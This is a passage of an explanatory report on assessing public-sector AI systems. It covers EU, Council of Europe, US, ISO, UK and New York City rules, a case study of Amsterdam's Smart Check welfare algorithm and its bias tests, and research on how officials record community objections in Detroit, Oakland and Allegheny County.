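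Older EU law is slightly stronger on consulting affected people. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation planning risky processing of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". Since the July amendments, a deployer can include parts of its data protection assessment in its rights assessment or refer to them. If a city has already asked tenants about privacy, their answers could reach the authority this way. But data protection questions may not cover whether tenants think a chatbot should give this advice at all. The EU's AI Office has to provide a questionnaire for rights assessments, and including a question about who took part would at least make deployers disclose if they had consulted nobody. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the key elements of a possible template.

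These duties do not yet apply. The EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including Article 27, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council say the extra burden on companies comes from delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

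Many older systems will have longer to comply. If a system is already in use when the rules begin to apply, it has to comply only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that starts using a welfare model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before it has to comply with these rules.

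### HUDERIA and its engagement process

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, published the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) for public bodies and companies that want to assess an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method has four elements: an analysis of the system and its context, a process for engaging affected people and other stakeholders, a detailed assessment of risks, and a plan for reducing them.

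The first element includes HUDERIA's "zero questions", which cover whether AI suits the problem, whether existing methods would work better, and whether the organisation has enough staff and money to control the risks. Assessors also examine technical evidence about the system's data, known limitations and possible bias. They judge each possible harm by how serious and how likely it is, how many people it would affect and for how long, and how far it could be reversed.

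The engagement process has five steps. A council using it for the housing benefit chatbot would start by identifying groups at particular risk and those with little influence over the system. The assessors would then do a "positionality reflection", considering how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. A team in which nobody has claimed a benefit might realise that it needs claimants' help. The team would then set objectives for the engagement, choose a method that suits the participants, and carry out and document the engagement.

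HUDERIA also recommends publishing the findings and the plan for dealing with them. But it is not legally binding, even on countries that have joined the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and an organisation can skip the engagement process or use only parts of it. The Council of Europe approved the method in February 2025 and the first supporting materials a year later. It published them together in April 2026, but had not yet released the detailed questions and examples for engagement.

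### Federal agencies, ISO and the UK

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which binds US federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems or stop using any that fell short.

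The technical requirements are to test systems before use and monitor them once they are in use. On the organisational side, agencies must train operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They must also complete an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not work on the system. This gives some protection against developers reviewing their own work, though the reviewer still works for the same agency.

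Under the current memorandum, agencies are to seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate, so an official can decide not to seek it. The March 2024 memorandum it replaced was firmer. It required agencies to consult affected communities about AI that could affect their rights, and not to use a system if the feedback convinced them that the system would do more harm than good. Under the current memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer can also waive a minimum practice for a particular system. Agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses and summaries of waivers, but not the full impact assessments.

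ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives organisations guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and society. It covers when to assess a system, who should approve the assessment, and what to record about the system's data, model, uses, benefits and harms. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, requires organisations to assess these effects, and 42005 explains how they might do it. 42005 consists of recommendations, so an organisation cannot fail it. An assessor should identify the people a system affects, but the organisation decides whether to consult them and whether to publish the result.

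The UK's roadmap for third-party assurance aims to improve the supply of assurance, partly through an £11 million innovation fund, but it does not require organisations to commission technical audits, organisational assessments or community input. Other rules impose some duties. Central government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools, and British data protection law has kept the clause about seeking people's views where appropriate. An English council with a housing benefit chatbot might therefore have to explain why it did not ask tenants about the use of their data, but no general rule requires it to ask whether they want the chatbot.

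### New York's audit-only law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, takes a narrower approach. Employers may use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The law does not require anyone to examine how recruiters use the scores or to ask candidates about their experience.

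The main measure is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects or rejects people,

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose a tool screens 600 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
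| White women | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 100 | 37 | 37% | 0.93 |
| Black women | 100 | 25 | 25% | 0.63 |

The tool selects 39% of men and 31.7% of women, a ratio of 0.81. It selects 37.5% of white applicants and 31% of black applicants, a ratio of 0.83. Both ratios are above the four-fifths threshold used in US employment law. How badly black women do is visible only in the combined categories of race and sex, and New York was right to require them.

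The ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that selected people at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample. The required audit also leaves out age and disability. If a video interview tool gave low scores to people who stammer, the auditor could calculate every ratio correctly and still miss the problem. An applicant who stammers would be much more likely to raise it if asked.

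Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the example could publish the 0.63 ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The city seems to have expected publicity to put pressure on employers, which can work only if they publish their results.

Few employers posted audit reports in the first months of New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices telling candidates about the use of such tools. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used automated tools and others may have decided that theirs were exempt. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion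 or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who says that a recruiter considers the score alongside everything else can therefore conclude that the law does not apply, and outsiders cannot check this from the employer's website.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two concerning these tools in about two years. When the comptroller's auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, three quarters of the calls did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

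This record does not prove that technical audits alone are useless, because poor enforcement could undermine a broader law too. But the law's narrow scope made enforcement harder. If inspectors could demand a list of an employer's tools and interview recruiters about how they use the scores, they could test the employer's claim to be exempt. A complaints system also works badly when the people entitled to complain cannot see the violation. Rejected applicants rarely know whether software ranked them, let alone whether the employer commissioned an audit.

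### Should community input be mandatory?

The table shows how little the instruments require on community input.

| Instrument | Technical evidence | Organisational evidence | Input from affected people | Force | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU conformity assessment | Required | Required, about the developer | Not required | Binding, from December 2027 for most stand-alone systems | Entry in a database, with exceptions |
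| EU rights assessment | Developer's information | Oversight, governance and complaints | Optional | Binding on public bodies and some companies, from December 2027 | Summary from public authorities, with exceptions |
| HUDERIA | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended where the risk warrants it | Voluntary | Recommended |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Required | Required | Where appropriate | Binding on federal agencies, with waivers | Inventories and waiver summaries |
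| ISO/IEC 42005 | Recommended records | Recommended procedures | Optional | Voluntary | Organisation decides |
| UK assurance roadmap | Not required | Not required | Not required | Government policy | No duty |
| Local Law 144 | Bias audit required | Not required | Candidates receive notice only | Binding on employers | Summary of the audit |

Oakland, California, holds public meetings before its council decides whether to approve surveillance technology. The proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act, reintroduced in June 2025, would require developers to "meaningfully consult" relevant stakeholders when they assess a system's impact.

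The main argument for a duty to consult affected people is that organisations seldom do so voluntarily. Consultation costs them money and may raise objections that delay a project, while most of the benefits go to people who have no say in the budget. A duty could also make organisations consult before they sign a contract, which would avoid the late timing of the Magic Notes sessions. Ullstein and colleagues call the AI Act a missed opportunity because such a duty would have made companies build lasting ways of working with communities.

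Cost is a serious objection, though it depends heavily on the method. At Nesta's rates of £70 to £90 per person, paying the 144 people in the Consult sessions would cost about £10,000 to £13,000, before recruitment, venues and staff. A council with 15 high-risk tools could spend over £150,000 on payments alone. But paying 20 claimants £70 each would cost £1,400, and that might be enough to discover that tenants are afraid to ask about a partner. Councils could not measure how common the fear is from such a small group, but a law need not require a representative survey for every tool. Councils buying the same product could also share findings about it and pay only for local discussions of how each will use it.

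Delay from consultation matters most when a tool would help people. If a translation tool would let refugees understand medical advice, a six-week consultation would make them wait that much longer for it. It would be reasonable to exempt emergencies and hold the consultation soon after the tool goes into use. In ordinary purchases, consultation may add little time because it can run while the auditor tests the system and lawyers negotiate the contract. The EU has just given deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems 16 more months to prepare, which makes it harder to argue that six weeks is too long.

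The strongest objection to requiring consultation is that it can lead to token compliance. An organisation that does not want to listen can hold one meeting with a friendly charity and record that it took place. This could be worse than no consultation, because the organisation could then cite the meeting as evidence of public support. Frequent token meetings would also waste the time of the few local groups that every agency invites. Ullstein and colleagues note that participation can be exploitative, and that leaving the wrong people out can reinforce existing inequalities of power.

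A legal duty is more likely to work if an inspector can check its results. The law could require the deployer to publish its record of dissent and say what it changed as a result. An inspector could then ask several participants whether the account is accurate. This cannot force an official to keep an open mind, but such an account is much harder to fake than a record that a workshop took place.

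The case for a duty to consult affected people is much stronger for a model that ranks welfare claimants for investigation than for software that sorts a council's invoices, because claimants cannot opt out and a mistake can cost them their income. A sensible law would start with high-risk systems in public services. It would place the duty on the deployer, who knows which people the system will affect, because the developer of a model used in 50 countries could not consult everyone affected.

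Public authorities in the EU may not have to wait for such a law. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that EU law allows them to carry out broader or deeper assessments than Article 27 requires, or to decide against using AI, and that affected providers could not challenge those decisions under internal market or fundamental rights rules. If this is right, a city could now require consultation with claimants in every welfare AI project and state in its tenders that suppliers must answer claimants' questions.

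## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm: all three kinds of evidence on one system

From 2019 to 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. City analysts tested it for bias, officials put it through several formal assessments, and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates examined the plan. In March 2022 that council advised the city to stop. The city nevertheless used the model on real applicants in 2023, then abandoned it that November.

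Such a full record is unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of AI systems deployed by public bodies. Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that audited Rotterdam's model, obtained the Amsterdam system's code, several versions of its model and summary results for real applicants. The city, which has published its own account on the municipal website Open Research Amsterdam, disagrees with Lighthouse about how the 2023 pilot went.

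### What Smart Check was for

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and can pass doubtful ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw carried by the Pulitzer Center, cites a city adviser's figures that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

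Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. It used an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature, or piece of information about a person. Each curve converts the applicant's value for that feature into points, and the model adds these up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. An official can therefore see whether an applicant's assets or previous benefits raised the score more. Smart Check had 15 features, including these two and the number of addresses on file, but not gender or nationality. Applicants who scored above 0.56 would go to the investigators.

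The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas the existing process flagged only about 7% of people. The data therefore consisted of people whom somebody had already suspected, and the model could learn any prejudice in those suspicions.

### The Participation Council's advice to stop

The Participation Council was an official advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In late 2021 the Smart Check team gave it a detailed presentation on the model's purpose, data and variables, the bias analysis so far and the effect on staff's work. The members questioned the team, and two more meetings followed. Council members had more time than the participants in Nesta's trials and far more experience of the service, but they too depended on the developers for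 information about the model.

In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, saying the model would harm citizens' fundamental rights and add little value. According to Open Research Amsterdam's summary, the council objected that treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

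According to the council's letter, about 3% of applications were fraudulent. If investigators looked at 7% of applicants, four of every seven people they investigated would be innocent of fraud even if selection were perfect. But Smart Check looked for incorrect applications, including honest mistakes, so the share it was meant to find was probably higher than 3%. Caseworkers also read every application whether or not a model was used. The model added a score for each applicant, based on what investigators had found out about other people, and a reasonable person could object to that however accurate the score was.

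The city adopted the advice it could carry out by changing the model. It used fewer variables, removed age and others that could introduce bias, and took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly. But it declined to stop the project and did little about democratic control. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to begin the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, told the journalists that councillors were "being informed" and not asked to vote.

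The Participation Council withdrew from the project after about six months, so its members never assessed the version that the city eventually used on applicants. In a list of examples of citizen participation, Open Research Amsterdam credits the council with "valuable input" on Smart Check but does not mention that the council had advised the city to stop.

### The first test and the repair

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

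The analysts judged fairness mainly by the false positive share, the proportion of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because the city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure reflected how efficient the predictions were rather than how they affected vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports calculated both measures and two others for the original model.

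| Original model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, out of those flagged) | 33.3% | 39.6% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and by the false positive rate they were 70% more likely. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag against them was more often mistaken. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

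The city's choice of measure had a consequence that is easy to overlook. If *p* is the proportion of a group who are worth investigating, then

false positive share = (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

The figures in the table imply that *p* was about 60% for the non-Dutch applicants in this data and 47% for the Dutch. If the city had made the two shares exactly equal, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to find would still have been 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as a Dutch applicant in the same position (0.53/0.40), so spreading the burden evenly across groups would not have protected innocent people in each group equally.

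The analysts also tested the caseworkers, which few organisations do before they replace a human process. The caseworkers' mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

To repair the model, the city reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. In an invented example, staff have labelled 40 of 100 Western people and 60 of 100 non-Western people worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups appear to contain 50 such cases. Among people labelled not worth investigating, the weights are reversed, with each Western person counting as 0.83 and each non-Western person as 1.25. The model is then less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

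The reweighting almost closed the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The arithmetic rules out equality on every measure, but it doesn't rule out improving two at once, so Lighthouse overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. The result was still predictable here, because flags against non-Dutch applicants were already right more often, and a model that flags them less readily will tend to pick out only the clearer cases.

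The repair also made things worse for full-time parents. They had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting increased the difference. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

### Two accounts of the 2023 pilot

In the pilot the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The accounts of what happened differ on basic points.

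| | Open Research Amsterdam | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2023 | April to August | June to August |
| Performance compared with caseworkers | Appeared better | More investigations, and hardly any change in the likelihood of finding an application worth investigating |
| Wrong flags | Fewer | Too many |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others |

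The city's public entry for the model, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, gives a third set of dates for the pilot, April to July. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the project ended in autumn 2024, but Lighthouse's methodology and the city's account both date the decision to end it to November 2023, so the later date is probably a mistake. The disagreement about when the pilot started matters more, because if Lighthouse's figures leave out April and May, its account and the city's may describe different sets of applications.

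The caseworkers' role is also unclear. The Pulitzer Center account says that a human reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register may explain the contradiction, because it describes an employee who checked the applications that the model had flagged. If this was the only human review, no caseworker screened all the applications without seeing the model's output, and a comparison would have to use caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

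The claims about wrong flags could both be true if the city means the proportion of flags that were wrong. Suppose caseworkers send 100 people to the investigators, who find nothing wrong in 55 cases, while the model sends 150 and they find nothing wrong in 75. The proportion of mistakes falls from 55% to 50%, but 20 more people are investigated needlessly. This reading is plausible because one of the pilot's stated goals was to reduce the proportion of false positives. If the city means that the number of wrong flags fell, the claims are hard to reconcile.

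The municipal evaluation from the end of 2023 should settle the question, but the city's project account summarises it in two sentences without figures. Lighthouse published its data and code, and its version fits better with what officials did next. Its account of the system's performance therefore deserves more weight, although all its figures for real applicants came from the city.

Lighthouse also convincingly attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. Suppose half the training cases were worth investigating and the scores were accurate probabilities for those cases. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 times the odds for an average training case. If only 7% of real applicants are worth investigating, the average applicant's odds are 0.07/0.93 = 0.075. An applicant who scores 0.56 then has odds of 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, or a probability of about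 9%. The city would have been investigating people who were barely more suspicious than the average applicant. For the threshold to mark the same probability as it did in training, it would have to be about 0.94. The error could therefore have been large, but it would have been easy to correct. These figures are rough because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, not the true share.

The bias is harder to explain, and "inconclusive" may be a fair description of it. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a relative difference of 22%. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.2-percentage-point gap would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 points, so chance could explain it. If the model wrongly flagged 25% of men and 30.5% of women, the relative difference would be the same, but the interval would be roughly 1 to 10 points, and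 chance would be an unlikely explanation.

### How well the city ran the project

Much of the organisational evidence is favourable. The city carried out a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate it and a third would make the decision, and staff would learn not to trust the model too readily. An assessor would still have wanted to know how often the first employee overruled the model.

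Amsterdam was also unusually open. In other investigations, Lighthouse Reports had fought for over a year to obtain this kind of material, but Amsterdam complied at once with its January 2023 request. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them and returned the totals. The tests covered eight ways of grouping applicants, three datasets, and the model before and after reweighting. The journalists had to trust that the totals were genuine, but they saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely agreed with internal reports.

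The same exercise exposed weak record-keeping. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions stayed the same, but an organisation that cannot reproduce its analysis will struggle to find out why a model behaves differently a year later.

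A more serious weakness was the label "worth investigating", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. The label determines what counts as a wrong flag, so it affects the audit as well as the model. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 40 in each group have nothing wrong. If staff clear all 40 of the Dutch applicants but only 30 of the non-Dutch ones, the audit will record more wrong flags against Dutch people, even though the model treated both groups alike. The pilot's errors were skewed against women and Dutch nationals, the same pattern the city had earlier found among its caseworkers. This may be a coincidence, but biased labels could also produce it.

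Officials also heard from Hans de Zwart, a philosopher of technology and former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, who had been informally advising the city on its AI systems. He was partly an insider, since the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Responsible IT* describes his research group as a collaborator of the municipality. De Zwart saw the Smart Check plan in February 2023 and warned in a letter that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as women with a migration background. He also warned that this unfairness would be hard to detect.

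A rough calculation supports his point. Dividing 1,600 applicants by sex, nationality, parenthood and three age bands gives 24 groups of about 67 people. If every applicant had the same one-in-ten chance of being wrongly flagged, one group could easily have 3 mistakes and another 11 by chance.

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Late that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for social affairs, announced he was stopping the pilot. According to Open Research Amsterdam, he did so because the city had not met the condition of ruling out unintended discrimination "with certainty". Two parties asked for a technical session on the evaluation, which took place in March 2024, and on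 17 April the city council agreed to end both the pilot and further development.

No pilot could have met that condition, because a test can only show that a gap is probably smaller than some limit, and the city seems not to have settled on one. The city's executive replied to the local audit office's report on algorithms on 10 October 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*). It promised to discuss with the elected council how far the city could exclude bias, and planned that discussion for the first half of 2024. It also promised that high-risk algorithms would in future be submitted to it for approval.

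Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have added 4,000 to 6,000 applications. If the model wrongly flagged about 10% of people, the city would have needed about 14,000 applications in total to measure the gap between men and women to within one percentage point. An extra year would have helped but would not have given Groot Wassink certainty.

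### Who knew what first

| Finding | Who raised it first, and when | What later evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| Features such as age could discriminate | Participation Council, by March 2022 | The city removed age, but the first model was still biased by nationality and sex |
| The project lacked democratic control | Participation Council, by March 2022 | Councillors learned of it a year later |
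| The model wrongly flagged migrants more often | City analysts, May 2022 | Lighthouse confirmed it |
| Correcting one bias could leave others | De Zwart, early 2023 | Lighthouse found that the gap for parents had widened |
| The model sent more people to investigators | The pilot, 2023 | Lighthouse traced this partly to the threshold |

The Participation Council gave a general warning two months before the analysts had their results, but it was not specific enough to replace the tests. The council named age, while the tests found problems with nationality and sex, and nobody predicted that the errors in the pilot would fall on Dutch applicants. De Koning doubts that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. They had reason to be afraid, since an earlier national algorithm had played a part in falsely accusing nearly 35,000 parents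 of childcare benefit fraud. But if the council would have opposed any such model, being right about this one is little evidence that it can tell good models from bad.

The council also objected to scoring every applicant in order to catch a few, and to unelected officials deciding whether that was acceptable. The city could have answered both objections in 2022, because neither depended on a prediction or on the results of the bias tests.

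Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, says the council had always maintained that the caseworkers' existing process was discriminatory. The Smart Check analysts measured the discrimination and found which groups it affected.

### Should the advice have ended the project in 2022?

Defenders of the process can point out that the city tested the model before using it, published what it was doing and stopped when the results were poor. It spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the city's projection of €2.4 million a year in savings was right, a one in four chance of success would have justified the spending in the first year. And if the city had stopped in March 2022, it would not have run the test that revealed the caseworkers' bias.

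However, the projection left out the harm to people investigated for no reason, and the pilot appears to have increased their number. Applicants could opt out only by giving up their claim to benefits, and a collective right of refusal is easiest to justify in that situation. The council, the only body that spoke for them, had said no, but officials treated its objection as advice on how to improve the model. The end of the pilot does not vindicate the officials' decision, because Groot Wassink stopped the pilot over its results and the criticism he expected, and there is no sign that he was following the council's advice.

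The city should have treated the test and the pilot as separate decisions. The test of May 2022 affected no one, and its results were worth having whatever the city did next, so the council's objection was not a good enough reason to cancel it. But before officials used the model on people applying for welfare, the elected city council should have received the advice and voted on whether this kind of scoring was acceptable at all. If it had voted yes, officials could have run the model without acting on its scores while caseworkers screened every application as usual. That would have given them the direct comparison that the pilot apparently failed to provide, without sending anyone to the investigators because of a score.

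The city abolished the Participation Council in 2024, though there is no evidence that Smart Check was the reason. Its successor is also advisory. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) reserves at least six of the new council's twelve seats for welfare clients or representatives of their organisations. Caseworkers do the screening again, and their mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals when the city last measured them. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, according to the Pulitzer Center, had postponed publication several times by June 2025.

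## What official records show about the use made of community input

Amsterdam's officials recorded the Participation Council's advice to stop Smart Check, changed the model and carried on. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that public bodies often lose such advice earlier, when they turn what people said into an official record. They say officials record comments that fit their own categories, such as worries about data security, and filter out refusals, such as a demand not to use the system at all. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's argument that states simplify people's lives into categories they can administer.

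### How the study worked

Pandey and Saxena collected 22 documents on three American cases: a tool that scores families reported to child welfare services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania; police use of facial recognition in Detroit; and Oakland's rules on surveillance technology. The documents include contracts, policies, evaluations, ordinances and annual reports. The researchers coded each one for:

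- whether it quotes affected people, paraphrases them, counts them or omits them;
- the words it uses for their contribution, such as "feedback" or "opposition";
- the reasons it gives for the decision;
- where their views appear, for example in an appendix or as a condition that officials had to meet;
- points that people made elsewhere but that the document leaves out.

Allegheny County states that it sought the community's input and held six meetings about its project. Pandey and Saxena observe that the county is the grammatical subject of the sentence, which gives the number of meetings but not what anyone said at them.

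Both researchers coded all the documents and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often they had agreed, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on who did the coding. The last item on the list is the most open to dispute, because every document leaves out far more than it includes. Pandey and Saxena sensibly counted a point as missing only if other material in the collection showed that somebody had made it.

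### Detroit's facial recognition contract

Project Green Light is a Detroit police programme that receives live video from cameras at local businesses. In 2017 the police signed a contract for facial recognition software without public input or the city council's approval. A coalition of civil rights groups opposed the contract at a series of hearings, but in September 2020 the council voted to extend it.

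Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told councillors that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena conclude that in the official record, Petty's objection to the surveillance of Black residents became one more preference about public safety, which councillors could then treat as outweighed by others.

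Pandey and Saxena's evidence is thin because the document they analyse is a news report by the radio station WDET. A reporter chose which remarks to quote, so the report cannot establish that councillors never engaged with Petty's argument, though a transcript of the meeting might. Pandey and Saxena also say that the record contains opposition to renewing the contract but filtered out the demand not to use the technology, although the two are nearly the same. A simpler reading is that councillors understood the objection and voted against it.

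Their collection also includes a July 2019 draft of the police policy on facial recognition and the policy itself. Comparing the two could show whether the protests changed the policy, but the study does not report a comparison.

In 2021 the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. The police can bypass the vote in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves, and Petty predicted that they would do so repeatedly. This exception is a serious weakness, but the police could no longer sign a contract like the one from 2017 as a matter of routine.

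### Why Oakland was a partial exception

Oakland created its Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents had organised against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub at the city's port. Under a later ordinance, the city council may approve a surveillance technology only after considering the commission's recommendation. The council must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights are protected.

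Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions. Refusal was already an option in law before any particular consultation began. The commission is independent of the police. City departments must justify a technology, so residents do not have to prove that it is harmful. The departments must also report on their use of it every year. In Allegheny County, by comparison, officials held meetings voluntarily.

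The system still depended on the police cooperating. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff to gather information. In 2021 the campaign group Secure Justice sued, claiming that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested.

Oakland is better evidence about procedure than about results. The commission only makes recommendations, and the council has the power to refuse a technology. Pandey and Saxena give no example of either body turning one down. They also interpret the dispute over documents as a shift in the trap, from whether officials acknowledge opposition to whether they obey the law. Their argument is difficult to test because they treat both failure and partial success as support for it.

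### How Allegheny County developed its tool

Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports about children to investigate. The tool covers reports of neglect and similar concerns. State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse or severe neglect, whatever the tool predicts. The tool searches county records, such as those on earlier reports, time in jail and juvenile probation. It estimates the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years and converts this into a score from 1 to 20.

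According to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), an investigation is the default if any child in the household scores 18 or more and at least one is under 16, but a supervisor can overrule it. In such cases, staff see a "high-risk" label instead of the number.

Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) collects the main documents from the tool's first years. In 2014 the county invited proposals for making better use of its data, received 15 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The team and the county decided in mid-2015 to focus on the hotline. By 2019 the project had cost $1,185,424. About a third of that paid for two outside evaluations, and the published breakdown has no line for community engagement.

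Three of the six meetings were for selected stakeholders and funders. The county invited more than 30 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), to the other three. Pandey and Saxena say that the "community" at these meetings consisted of professionals and that families appear in the documents only as sources of data. But the county's process evaluation lists "consumer groups" among the intended audiences. In American social services, "consumers" usually means people who use the services. The evaluation also records that participants raised the possibility that the tool could worsen racial or socioeconomic disparities. Pandey and Saxena mention neither point. They are right that the evaluation does not quote a parent or record anyone objecting that the tool treats poverty as a danger to children.

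Their evidence that families held this objection comes from a 2019 study of workshops with affected communities, which is outside their 22 documents, so using it breaks their own rule. Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who co-wrote the study, had built the tool. The developers therefore knew about such objections and recorded them in an academic paper, so the absence of these objections from the county's documents does not show that nobody in the project was able to hear them.

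Two ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, reviewed the plan before launch. They approved it subject to conditions such as training and monitoring, and could hardly imagine an ethical objection to using whichever tool predicts best. They recognised that the data reflected racial disparities, but thought these less troubling than in policing because a high score leads to an inquiry intended to help the family. A parent who fears losing a child may not accept that the inquiry is meant to help. In its reply to the review, the county said that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns, since it already held the data and hotline staff could already see it. The county calls the review independent, but according to the developers' report, Dare and Gambrill both belonged to the consortium that won the contract.

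The consultancy Hornby Zeller Associates then evaluated how the county had introduced the tool. It interviewed staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge, but apparently no parents. It also surveyed the hotline screeners. Half were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately, and 83% thought its scores were wrong at least occasionally. One recommendation was to "increase user buy-in", which treats the screeners' doubts as a problem with the screeners.

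### What the 2023 impact evaluation found

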